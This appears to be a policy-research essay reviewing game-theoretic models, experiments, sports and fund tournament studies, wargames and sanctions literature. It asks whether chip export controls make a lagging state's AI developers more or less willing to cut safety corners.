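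The paper's general result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race (14% in the example), which Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance. If this product is no more than twice the small risk, nobody deploys early. If it is larger than that but below a second threshold, a tie is riskier than a race with a gap, and above the second threshold the race with a gap is riskier. Stafford and colleagues prove this when the small risk is low enough, the larger risk is intermediate, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. Their numerical checks suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

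The laggard gambles only if its hostility and its chance of success are both high. A very hostile state with almost no chance of success waits, and so does a capable state that could accept losing. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race in which level runners have too much to lose by cheating, runners far behind give up, and those in between know they can win only by cutting the course short.

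But a state far behind still gambles if its crude version of the technology has a decent chance of working. In one extension of the model, even the highest knowledge level carries some risk, so a state at level 3 can face a rival at level 1. This large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest arrangement when either is low.

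The main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, which is closer to an ordinary industrial or military accident. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the Second World War, when the US military adopted new types of aircraft quickly and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. But the leader's behaviour depends on who would be harmed. If a disaster would hurt both sides, a reckless laggard can make the leader less careful too, because the leader sometimes deploys a riskier version itself to end the race before the laggard can cause one.

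### What losing chips would change

Stafford and colleagues mention powerful hardware among the things that determine how much performance and safety a state can achieve, but their model doesn't treat compute as a separate quantity. They also give both states the same rate of learning. Any conclusion about chip controls is therefore an inference from the model, and it depends on what the controls take away.

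If the controls make an early attempt less likely to succeed, they encourage restraint. In the example, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 gambles when each attempt has a 3% chance of winning, but waits if a chip shortage cuts that chance to 1%. If the controls instead slow the laggard's learning, they encourage gambling, because waiting now offers less hope of catching up. Earlier evidence suggested that the chip shortage has hurt Chinese developers' ability to serve models at scale more than it has hurt the models' quality. That would favour restraint for uses that need a lot of computing power, but it would matter much less for a cyberweapon or research agent that could run on a modest number of chips.

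A laggard that is too weak to gamble grows more reckless as it starts to recover, and becomes careful again only when it gets close to the leader. If controls keep China far behind for three years and then fail, because of smuggling or better domestic chips, China would go through this reckless period later, possibly with more powerful systems.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that when a hostile laggard is ready to gamble, outsiders might reduce the danger by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. They warn against treating this as general advice. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the risk, but changing the gap between the two sides can raise or lower it. They think building trust or dissuading both sides from deploying may work better.

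Safety research can also backfire in this model. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and deploying a version one level below the most capable carries a 5% risk. If the most capable version carries a risk of more than about 20%, neither state deploys it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, but both states would deploy their most capable version if the laggard caught up. Below 17%, both deploy it at every stage. So a technical advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would remove the danger that had deterred both states from deploying their most capable version. This is less of a problem at high enmity, where the states may already be deploying their riskiest versions and any improvement in safety helps.

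The model has no cost of effort, and a state cannot leave the race. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a laggard could give up, corner-cutting would peak when it was close to doing so. When there are several equilibria, they report only the safest, so their figures could understate the risk in a real race.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice. Each of two states can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. A pausing state takes full precautions and can still win. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its system will escape control. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

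A capability gap and a degree of uncertainty, σ (sigma), determine who wins. If both states pause, the laggard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(gap ÷ σ)).

If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the effect is the same as subtracting 0.15 from the gap. With σ at 0.1, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from about 27% to 62% when the gap is 0.1, and from about 5% to 18% when the gap is 0.3.

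Suppose both states value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0, and a disaster at −3.5. With the smaller gap, pausing is worth 0.27 to the laggard and racing is worth 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3.5), or about 0.20, so the laggard prefers to pause as long as the leader does. With the larger gap, pausing is worth only 0.047 to the laggard and racing is worth 0.059, so it races. The leader still prefers to pause, because racing would risk its 82% chance of winning safely.

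In this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the opening to try to overtake. At a disaster cost of 3.5, this occurs only when the gap is above about 0.19. At smaller gaps, the two states either make the same choice or have to rely on trust, because each would pause if it expected the other to pause.

Here the laggard becomes more willing to race the further it falls behind, because only the winner can cause a disaster. A laggard with a small chance of winning also has a small chance of causing harm, so the expected harm from carelessness shrinks along with the expected gain from winning. At very large gaps, racing multiplies the laggard's chance of winning by about 4.5, however small that chance was.

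Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own system, but leave this for future work. A small change to their payoffs shows how much this possibility matters. Suppose the laggard finishes its system whoever wins, and that system has the same 15% chance of causing a disaster. The last two columns of the table show how bad a disaster would have to be, in multiples of the value of a safe win, to stop the laggard from racing against a pausing leader.

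| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning, pausing and racing | Deterring cost if only the winner can cause a disaster | Deterring cost if the loser can too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 27%, 62% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 5%, 18% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1%, 3% | 4.1 | 0.1 |

If only the winner can cause a disaster, a wider gap always makes the laggard harder to deter from racing. If the loser can cause one too, the temptation to race is greatest at a moderate gap and almost disappears at a large one. Handicapping a laggard that is already far behind therefore has opposite effects depending on whether it expects its own system to be dangerous even if it comes second. The effect depends on the same condition in Jensen's model.

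The laggard's recklessness is also a poor predictor of the total risk. If the loss from a disaster is 2 and only the winner can cause one, both states race at a gap of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 15%. At a gap of 0.3 the laggard still races but the leader pauses, and the chance falls to under 3%. If the loss is 3.5, the larger gap compares less favourably. At the smaller gap, the two states could both pause, at no risk, if they trusted each other, but at the larger gap this is impossible because the laggard races whatever the leader does.

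On Armstrong's scale, a disaster cost of 3.5 in a winner-takes-all race corresponds to an enmity of only 0.22, whereas Stafford's laggard gambles only when enmity reaches nearly 0.8. The two figures differ mostly because gambling adds much more risk of disaster in Stafford's model. Gambling raises the laggard's chance of a safe win by about 11 percentage points in both models, but it makes a disaster 36 points more likely in Stafford's and less than 3 points more likely in Roussel's. Neither increase in risk is based on measurements of AI systems, so the enmity at which a real laggard would start to gamble is unknown.

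When the outcome depends more on chance, cutting corners gives the laggard a smaller advantage. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at a gap of 0.3, the disaster cost needed to deter the laggard falls from 3.9 to 1.9. Making winning worth less relative to losing safely also lowers this cost. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, it would fall from 3.9 to about 2.5.

### When the leader is careless too

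These thresholds for deterring the laggard all assume that the leader pauses. Roussel's formulas give much higher ones if the leader races. The harm from a disaster would then have to be more than 13 times the value of a safe win to make the laggard pause at a gap of 0.1, and nearly 18 times at a gap of 0.3. The thresholds are higher because a laggard that pauses is still exposed to the leader's mistakes, so it mostly gives up its chance of winning.

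*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an extreme case of this reasoning, in which two identical players decide when to deploy a powerful AI system and coming second is worth almost nothing. Both players suffer equally if either causes a catastrophe, so the harm lowers the payoffs from deploying and from waiting by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice between them. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, even when it makes the expected value of deploying negative.

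The cancellation holds only if waiting makes no difference to the danger. In Stafford's example it makes a large difference, because the laggard's attempt carries an 11% risk and the leader's only 1%. But a Chinese developer that believed American companies were just as likely to lose control of their systems would be in something like Tan's position. It might consider safety important and still see little point in sacrificing speed for it.

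Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar trap when there are many firms. Above their critical market size, firms keep racing even though success has a negative expected value, because a rival's disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, the implication for limits on computing power is that, with few competitors, more resources can make development safer because firms can put resources into safety as well as speed. This is a reason to worry about denying developers chips when only a few are at the frontier. However, the result is about changing every firm's resources, and does not settle what happens when only the laggard loses them.

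### A laggard whose speed does no harm

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to a maximum that is the same for both. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and public preparedness, rises at a steady rate below that maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The likelihood of disaster per unit of time stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above it. Each firm's profit increases with its own capability and decreases with its rival's.

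In the "pacing equilibrium", the laggard always races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety or the laggard catches up. A leader already at the threshold can slow to the pace of safety progress. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at that pace. If capabilities are already too far above the threshold, the firms keep racing, because the lost growth and exposure to disaster while waiting for safety to catch up would be too great.

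In this model, only the most advanced system can cause a disaster, so a firm that is behind adds no danger by moving quickly. It also gains by closing the gap, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. A laggard can therefore put all its resources into catching up without gambling on safety. This is a reason not to treat rapid Chinese progress as evidence of poor safety.

Whether the leader slows down depends on how dangerous racing is and what it expects the laggard to do afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number. In an example where racing increases a firm's capability twice as fast as its safety, and a firm's own capability affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's capability does, lasting restraint is impossible if this number is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, there is both a racing equilibrium, in which both firms always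 race, and a pacing equilibrium. Above 1, the racing equilibrium disappears.

At a danger of 0.9, whether the leader is careful now depends on what it expects the laggard to do once they are level. If it expects restraint, it does better by slowing down and letting the laggard catch up. If it expects the laggard to keep racing, it races immediately, because that is worth 0.345 and slowing down is worth 0.340.

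Chip controls would lower the laggard's top speed, a case Fudenberg and Koh do not study. Their payoffs suggest that this would make the leader less willing to slow down, at least if every system above the threshold carries the same constant risk. Part of the leader's reward for restraint is that its rival also slows down, and a handicapped rival has less speed to give up. If the laggard's top speed were three quarters of the leader's, the lowest danger at which mutual restraint could last would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If the laggard could not outpace safety progress at all, it would never catch up, and the leader would slow down only at a danger of 1 or more. This inference goes against Armstrong's result, in which a wider gap makes the leader safer. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a leader with a safe margin still profits from going faster.

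The laggard's harmlessness also depends on the assumption that both firms benefit from the same safety threshold. If the leader kept its safety knowledge to itself, a less capable system could be the more dangerous one. Gan instead assumes that a catastrophe can begin at any laboratory. When one laboratory holds back in that model, its rivals partly slow down too, because their own research adds to the danger they share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a foreign laggard, but it fixes the laggard's research and safety programmes in advance, so it cannot show whether a handicap would change them.

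Distrust can make restraint impossible even when neither side is handicapped. An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can stop permanently but learn of each other's decisions with a delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Two rational firms would both prefer to stop, but if the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

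### What decides between gambling and restraint

A wider gap can make the laggard more or less careful. It encourages restraint if the laggard can no longer win but could still cause a disaster that would hurt it too. It encourages gambling if a risky attempt still has a reasonable chance of success and a cautious one does not.

Enmity has a more consistent effect. In Stafford's and Roussel's models, a laggard that minds losing more, relative to a disaster, is never more careful. Chip controls could directly increase enmity if Chinese leaders took them as proof that the United States would use an AI lead to hold China down permanently. None of these models includes that reaction, because each treats enmity as fixed before the race, regardless of what the leader does.

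If a losing system can also cause a disaster, a distant laggard has much more reason to be careful, but only if it expects the disaster to harm it. The developer of an open-weight model may believe that any harm would fall mainly on other people, or that there is no serious danger. It would then behave much like Roussel's laggard, which is harmed by its own carelessness only if it wins.

A laggard gambles only if it also believes that it can still win. Chinese models are only months behind, so Chinese developers probably resemble Stafford's capable laggard more than the one that has given up. Theory predicts that such a laggard will gamble if an American victory looks almost as bad as a disaster, and show restraint if that victory looks tolerable. Tighter chip controls would lower China's chance of winning, which would discourage gambling, but they could also raise enmity, which would encourage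 it.

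## Experiments and tournaments: how people behave when they fall behind

The race models assume that a laggard calculates its odds and chooses the option with the best expected result, but people do not always behave that way. One experiment put people into a simplified AI race, and economists have long studied athletes and fund managers who are behind partway through a contest. None of these people led a country or faced a chip shortage, but their behaviour can show whether falling behind tempts people to gamble, and whether the temptation fades once they are too far behind.

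### An AI race for small stakes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online to play companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

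At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 90%, each Unsafe choice therefore added 10 percentage points to the winner's risk. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a loser faced none.

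Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round on by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Both of the study's preregistered hypotheses, which the researchers recorded before collecting data so that they could not fit them to the results, failed. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they played Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. The second was that people's taste for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles beforehand, would predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

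The first failure casts doubt on precise predictions from race models. The experiment builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, if Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large and close, players choose Unsafe development until the risk of a setback exceeds about 78%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to the experiment's rules and predicts, at its main setting, that Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% when the risk rises from 60% to 90%. Real players hardly reacted to that change. The model fits their behavior better if it assumes that they choose with a lot of random noise, which suggests that in practice people would switch less sharply than race models predict.

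### Falling behind, or copying the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked at how people's choices depended on what had already happened in their race. The researchers chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the planned ones fail, so a chance finding is more likely.

The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player would play Unsafe, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest model. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would rise to about 65% after the rival played Unsafe.

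When both players had just played Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to play Unsafe: the coefficient for race position is −0.296 per step of lead (p = 0.048). If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the model adds 0.466 to this coefficient (p = 0.011), which reverses its sign. The table sums the coefficients for each combination of last moves. Its last column gives the chance that a player one step behind plays Unsafe, assuming the chance is 50% when the players are level.

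| Own last move | Rival's last move | Coefficient per step of lead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 | 45% |

People who had just been careful tended to take more risks when they fell behind, while those already taking risks played slightly more safely, if there was any difference.

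Even the first of these results is fragile. If the model leaves out the player's opening move, the position coefficient shrinks to −0.238 (p = 0.113), and in the preregistered analysis its p-value is 0.064. In simpler models without interactions, the coefficient is slightly positive, which would mean players who were ahead took more risks. The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports.

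One problem is that positions weren't assigned at random. Players fall behind by playing Safe more often than their rivals, so those who are behind tend to be the more cautious people. Pham and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This sorting probably hides some of the effect of falling behind, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random could separate the effect of falling behind from the players' existing caution.

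The re-analysis also suggests that players' choices depended more on copying their rival than on their position in the race. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in a model of human choices, more than any other factor. When Pham and colleagues sorted the players into four rough types, half were aggressive starters who tended to respond in kind to their rival's moves, and 39% were cautious starters. Only 5.6% were a "catch-up" type. If developers behaved like these players, Chinese developers' caution would depend more on whether American developers appeared careful than on the size of the gap.

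### What the experiment leaves out

Because losers never suffer a setback, a player who is certain to lose has no reason to play Safe and earns about 3p more per round by playing Unsafe. The game, like Roussel's original model, therefore cannot show a player who is far behind becoming careful for fear of causing a disaster that would hurt it too. Han and colleagues report that their theoretical results hold when players share the harm from a setback, but they did not test shared harm in the experiment with people.

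Nobody held any player back, either. Both players in a pair had the same speeds available, and a player fell behind only through their own choices and their rival's. A closer test of chip controls would let one player slow the other down, to see whether this raised the slowed player's enmity.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people less careful. The players were individuals who spent about 20 minutes on the session for £2 and a bonus of at most £5, whereas an AI company has managers, investors and a government to answer to. A company may be more cautious than these players, or much less cautious if it thinks its survival depends on catching up.

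### Why a laggard gains from variance

In a contest that rewards only first place, doubling the size of the possible gains and losses helps whoever is behind, even though it would not improve the average result of an ordinary investment. A competitor who is behind and plays safe will probably lose, and losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.

Suppose the leader's score is fixed, and the laggard's final score is its current score plus a random amount that averages zero. The laggard can choose a cautious strategy, with a standard deviation of 5 points, or a risky one, with a standard deviation of 10.

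| Points behind | Chance of catching up, cautious | Chance of catching up, risky | Gain from risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5 | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| 10 | 2% | 16% | 14 points |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 2% | 2 points |
| 30 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, prove that in a two-player contest where taking risks carries no penalty, the player who is behind takes as much risk as possible, however large or small the gap, and the leader takes none. With three or more players, the leader plays it safe only if its lead is large enough, because one of several rivals may get lucky.

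Gambling usually has a drawback, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how far behind the laggard is. If the drawback is as bad as losing 5 percentage points of winning chance, gambling is worthwhile when the laggard is 5 or 10 points behind but not when it is 20 behind. The laggard therefore becomes more willing to gamble as it first falls behind, then less willing once it is far behind. Stafford's model, in which capable and hostile laggards gamble and hopeless ones wait, produces a similar pattern for much the same reason.

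How much risk a laggard takes depends on how far behind or ahead it thinks it is. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that overconfident players take less risk than rational ones if they believe they have a large advantage, but choose a high-risk strategy if they believe they have a modest one. So a laggard that wrongly thinks it is slightly ahead could be more reckless than one that knows it is behind.

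Falling behind can also discourage a competitor and reduce its effort. The leader has more to gain from trying hard because it is closer to the prize. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) calls this the leading effect and contrasts it with the laggard's feeling that it has nothing to lose. Brown (2011) found that other golfers performed worse when a superstar who was very likely to win took part. A discouraged AI developer might stop rushing, but it might also stop safety testing, since that takes effort too.

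"Risk" in this theory means variation in the player's own result, which is only loosely related to safety. A Chinese developer could take this kind of risk by committing its chips to an unproven training method. If the method failed, the developer would fall further behind, but nobody else would be harmed. Cutting safety corners, by contrast, gains speed fairly reliably, but much of the harm may fall on others if it goes wrong. Evidence that laggards take more risks therefore supports the worry about chip controls only if laggards would cut safety corners rather than take risks that harm only themselves.

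### Weightlifters in sixth place

Weightlifting is useful for studying risk-taking because athletes must announce each weight before they try to lift it. A heavier weight scores more but the lift is more likely to fail, so the announcement shows how much risk the athlete meant to take, whether or not the lift succeeded. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. The typical athlete's rank changed by more than six places during a competition, so the researchers could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

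Athletes in sixth place announced weights about 1.8 kg heavier than when they were in first, which is half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and from about 17th place athletes took no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero think this is because catching up becomes less likely, which is what the theory predicts when taking risks has a downside.

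Two details support their reading. Athletes became noticeably bolder just below third place, the last position that earns a medal. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the competitor above them was close and the one below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite situation. People seem to take risks when a medal or a higher rank is within reach.

The effect is modest, though. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the athlete in sixth place accepts a risk of failure roughly 2 points higher. Athletes also keep their earlier successful lifts if they fail, and someone who could lose everything might be less bold.

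Applying this to AI requires guessing where on the curve a developer would be. One that is six to nine months behind, in a field with few serious rivals, is probably closer to sixth place than to 17th. If so, somewhat tighter limits on its computing power could make it more willing to take risks, and only much tighter limits would make it less willing. But there is no way to convert months into ranks, and a rank does not measure the size of the gap.

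A newer study of lifting confirms part of the pattern. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024; last revised March 2026) uses records of about 267,000 entrants in official bench press competitions, mostly amateurs with no prize money at stake. Lifters chose heavier weights when they had a chance to overtake the rival just above them, and were then less likely to succeed, especially on their third and last attempt.

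Lifters also chose heavier weights when the rival just below was threatening to pass them. This suggests that a close rival can push someone who is ahead to take risks too. Nishihata and Otani looked only at the nearest rival on either side, so their results apply to close races and don't show whether people give up when they are far behind.

### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

Investors move money into the funds with the best results for the calendar year, so fund managers compete in a sort of annual tournament. A manager who is behind in June has six months to catch up. In 1996 Brown, Harlow and Starks found that trailing mutual funds took more risk in the second half of the year than leading ones, and many people took this as proof that managers who fall behind gamble. But in 2001 Busse found no evidence that trailing funds increased their risk.

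The study by Chen and colleagues is larger, with 58,419 yearly records from 1999 to 2022, and it suggests the opposite. They measured risk as volatility, which is how much a fund's returns vary. Funds in the middle of the ranking typically reduced their annual volatility by about 2 percentage points in the second half of the year. Funds in the top fifth reduced it by a further 0.42 points, and funds in the bottom fifth by a further 0.34. The further behind a trailing fund was, the more it cut its risk.

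This helps to explain the older result. Trailing funds end up taking slightly more risk than leading ones, but only because the leaders cut theirs by more. A study that only compares the two groups could easily conclude, wrongly, that falling behind made the trailing funds more reckless. Similarly, if American AI companies became more careful as their lead grew, Chinese companies would look more reckless by comparison even if they hadn't changed.

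Chen and colleagues' theory does not explain why trailing funds become cautious. They suggest that managers who are doing badly may fear being fired, which a failed gamble would make more likely. Trailing funds become less cautious towards the end of the year.

Among hedge funds, by contrast, both the worst and the best performers at mid-year increased their volatility relative to other funds, and the worst did so more. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) found this using 10,274 yearly records from 2013 to 2022, drawn from confidential filings to the US financial regulator. Monthly returns were about 0.2 percentage points more volatile for a fund at the bottom than for one at the top, compared with an average volatility of 4%. An earlier study of hedge funds found little sign that poor performers increased their volatility, perhaps because it relied on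 voluntary reports, in which funds can hide bad months.

Trailing mutual funds cut their risk and trailing hedge funds raise it, although both are behind in a contest for investors' money. Their managers face different incentives. Hedge fund managers usually earn an extra fee if returns exceed a set level and pay nothing back if the fund loses money, so they gain more from a lucky gamble than they lose from an unlucky one. Hedge funds whose investors could easily withdraw money took on more risk after poor results. Those that borrowed took on less, and Gadgil and Andrews think lenders may hold them back.

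Fear of dismissal can make people take more risk or less. *Risk of Outsourcing* (2026) looks at outside advisers hired to run funds, who lose the contract and most of their income if they do badly. It argues that those close to their target at mid-year have the strongest reason to gamble, since a bit of luck could save their contract. This is the same hump-shaped pattern as in weightlifting.

Developers in the same country could therefore respond to the same gap in opposite ways. A company that expects its government to punish a safety failure severely is like the mutual fund manager who fears being fired. A company that will go out of business unless its next model succeeds is more like the adviser just short of the target. Chip controls could create more companies of the second kind by making it harder for weak developers to survive.

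### Games in which the chips run short

Governments, unlike athletes and fund managers, can attack their rivals or steal their equipment. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies as they compete to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

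Teams in the game have unequal resources, and they all try to collect researchers, data and computing power. The supply of chips sometimes breaks down, often because of a conflict over Taiwan. According to the facilitators, these disruptions slow AI progress without stopping it and make the situation less stable.

Players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most powerful system. Theft of model weights or technical secrets was among the most common moves across the games. Companies tended to stress safety to governments and neglect it internally, but the facilitators describe this as a general effect of racing and do not single out the companies that were behind.

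This evidence is weak because it relies on the memories of three facilitators, who report recurring patterns without counting how often each occurred. The players were also acting out roles in a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is unsurprising that such risks came up. A disrupted supply chain also differs from a deliberate restriction on one side.

Still, the games include options that the race models and the sports studies leave out. In most of those models and studies, a laggard can only choose how careful to be with its own work. If a state that is short of chips can steal a rival's model or threaten its data centres, it may have less need to cut corners on safety, though this would hardly make the world safer.

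## Sanctions research: when denied states concede, resist or escalate

Governments cut rivals off from goods and technology long before AI chips existed, and political scientists have collected hundreds of cases. Most of this research is about whether the country under pressure (the target) gives the country applying it (the sender) what it wants. It does not record whether targets became more or less careful with dangerous technology, but it does cover governments with a great deal at stake, including some that had lost access to parts for a weapon they badly wanted.

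### How researchers count successes

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and is the source of the best-known dataset. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its goal and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. This is a fairly low bar, since a 9 means that the sender partly achieved its goal and sanctions contributed modestly. Some cases had several goals or phases, so there are 204 observations, of which 70 (34%) were successes.

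Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He thought that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. For example, the book counted British sanctions on Argentina in 1982 as a success, although British troops had retaken the Falkland Islands. Of the remaining 17 cases, eight produced no meaningful concession, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. His recount lowers the success rate from about 35% to about 4%.

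Hufbauer and colleagues disagree with Pape mostly about when sanctions deserve credit. They give sanctions partial credit for a result that force also helped to produce. Pape looks at what sanctions achieve alone, and when a government conceded soon after a military threat but long after sanctions began, he assumes that the threat caused the concession. His standard is better for judging whether economic denial by itself changes a government's behaviour, though it probably misses some cases in which sanctions helped.

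Both counts may also be too low because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions can do so as soon as the sender threatens them. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successes should therefore come at the threat stage. Senders would then mostly impose sanctions on targets that had already decided to endure them, and a study of only those cases would underestimate how often economic pressure works.

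*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27% if only concessions by the target count as successes and cases without a known outcome count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases without a known outcome are left out. On this broader definition there were 576 successes, and slightly under half of them (262) came before the sender had imposed anything. About 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat succeeded, compared with 37% of those that went further. The difference is in the direction Drezner expected, but it is not large. Nearly half of the cases in the dataset are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

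Other estimates fall within the same range. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, and gives about 20% for most targeted sanctions, including those on a single sector. The New York Times (2022) reported on the newer Global Sanctions Database, whose compilers judged that senders had completely achieved 35% of their goals. Yotov, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that sanctions are very painful economically but do not necessarily reach their goals.

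### Why rivals concede less

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) opens with two cases in which the costlier sanctions achieved less. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, almost the whole world joined in sanctions that cost Iraq roughly half its national product, but Iraq still refused to leave. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new housing in the occupied territories. This cost Israel much less, and nobody threatened force, but the Israeli government lost the next election, partly because of the dispute, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

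Drezner explains the difference by how many further disputes each target expected to have with the sender. A government under sanctions has to consider both the harm they do now and how giving in would weaken it in the next dispute. Conceding may give the sender a material advantage, and it shows that pressure works. A friend of the sender expects few further disputes, so it can decide based on immediate gains and losses, while a rival expects many and will endure a lot of pain to avoid weakening its position.

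Expecting future conflict makes the sender more willing to impose sanctions. It is reluctant to sanction a friend unless the friend would suffer much more than it would. It is more willing to sanction a rival, even at considerable cost, because it values harming the rival. Sanctions are therefore most common between rivals, where they achieve the least. The theory still expects a rival to make moderate concessions if the sanctions hurt it far more than they hurt the sender. Statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) strongly supported the theory.

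Later data from Hufbauer and colleagues show much the same pattern. The table gives success rates as percentages, by the sender's goal and the two countries' earlier relations.

| Sender's goal | All cases | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 51% | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Change of regime | 31% | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 21% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
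| Weakening the target's military | 31% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Other major policy change | 30% | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All goals | 34% | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Many of these percentages are based on only a few cases. The apparent exception, 40% for weakening an antagonist's military, includes the two world wars. Across all goals, sanctions against antagonistic targets succeeded nine times, but the sender used or threatened military force in seven of those cases, leaving two successes without force in about 47 attempts.

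Suppose the United States demanded that Chinese developers let outsiders test their models before release, and made access to chips depend on it. This would probably count as seeking a modest policy change. Sanctions with that goal succeed about half the time overall, but only 13% of the time against an antagonist. An American ally could treat the tests as a technical matter, but Chinese leaders would have to consider what the testers might learn, how long the tests would take, and what Washington would ask for next.

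This doesn't imply that China would be careless. Drezner's theory is about concessions to a demand, and a government can refuse a rival's demand while taking the same precaution for its own reasons. But a demand could make the precaution harder to adopt if adopting it came to look like giving in.

### Oil and Japan's decision for war

Japan in 1941 is the best-known example of a denied state that gambled. It imported about 90% of its oil, and the United States supplied at least three quarters of those imports. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), the Roosevelt administration began restricting exports to Japan in 1940 in response to its war in China, starting with aviation fuel, scrap iron and some grades of steel. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which put them within reach of oil in the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese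 assets in the United States.

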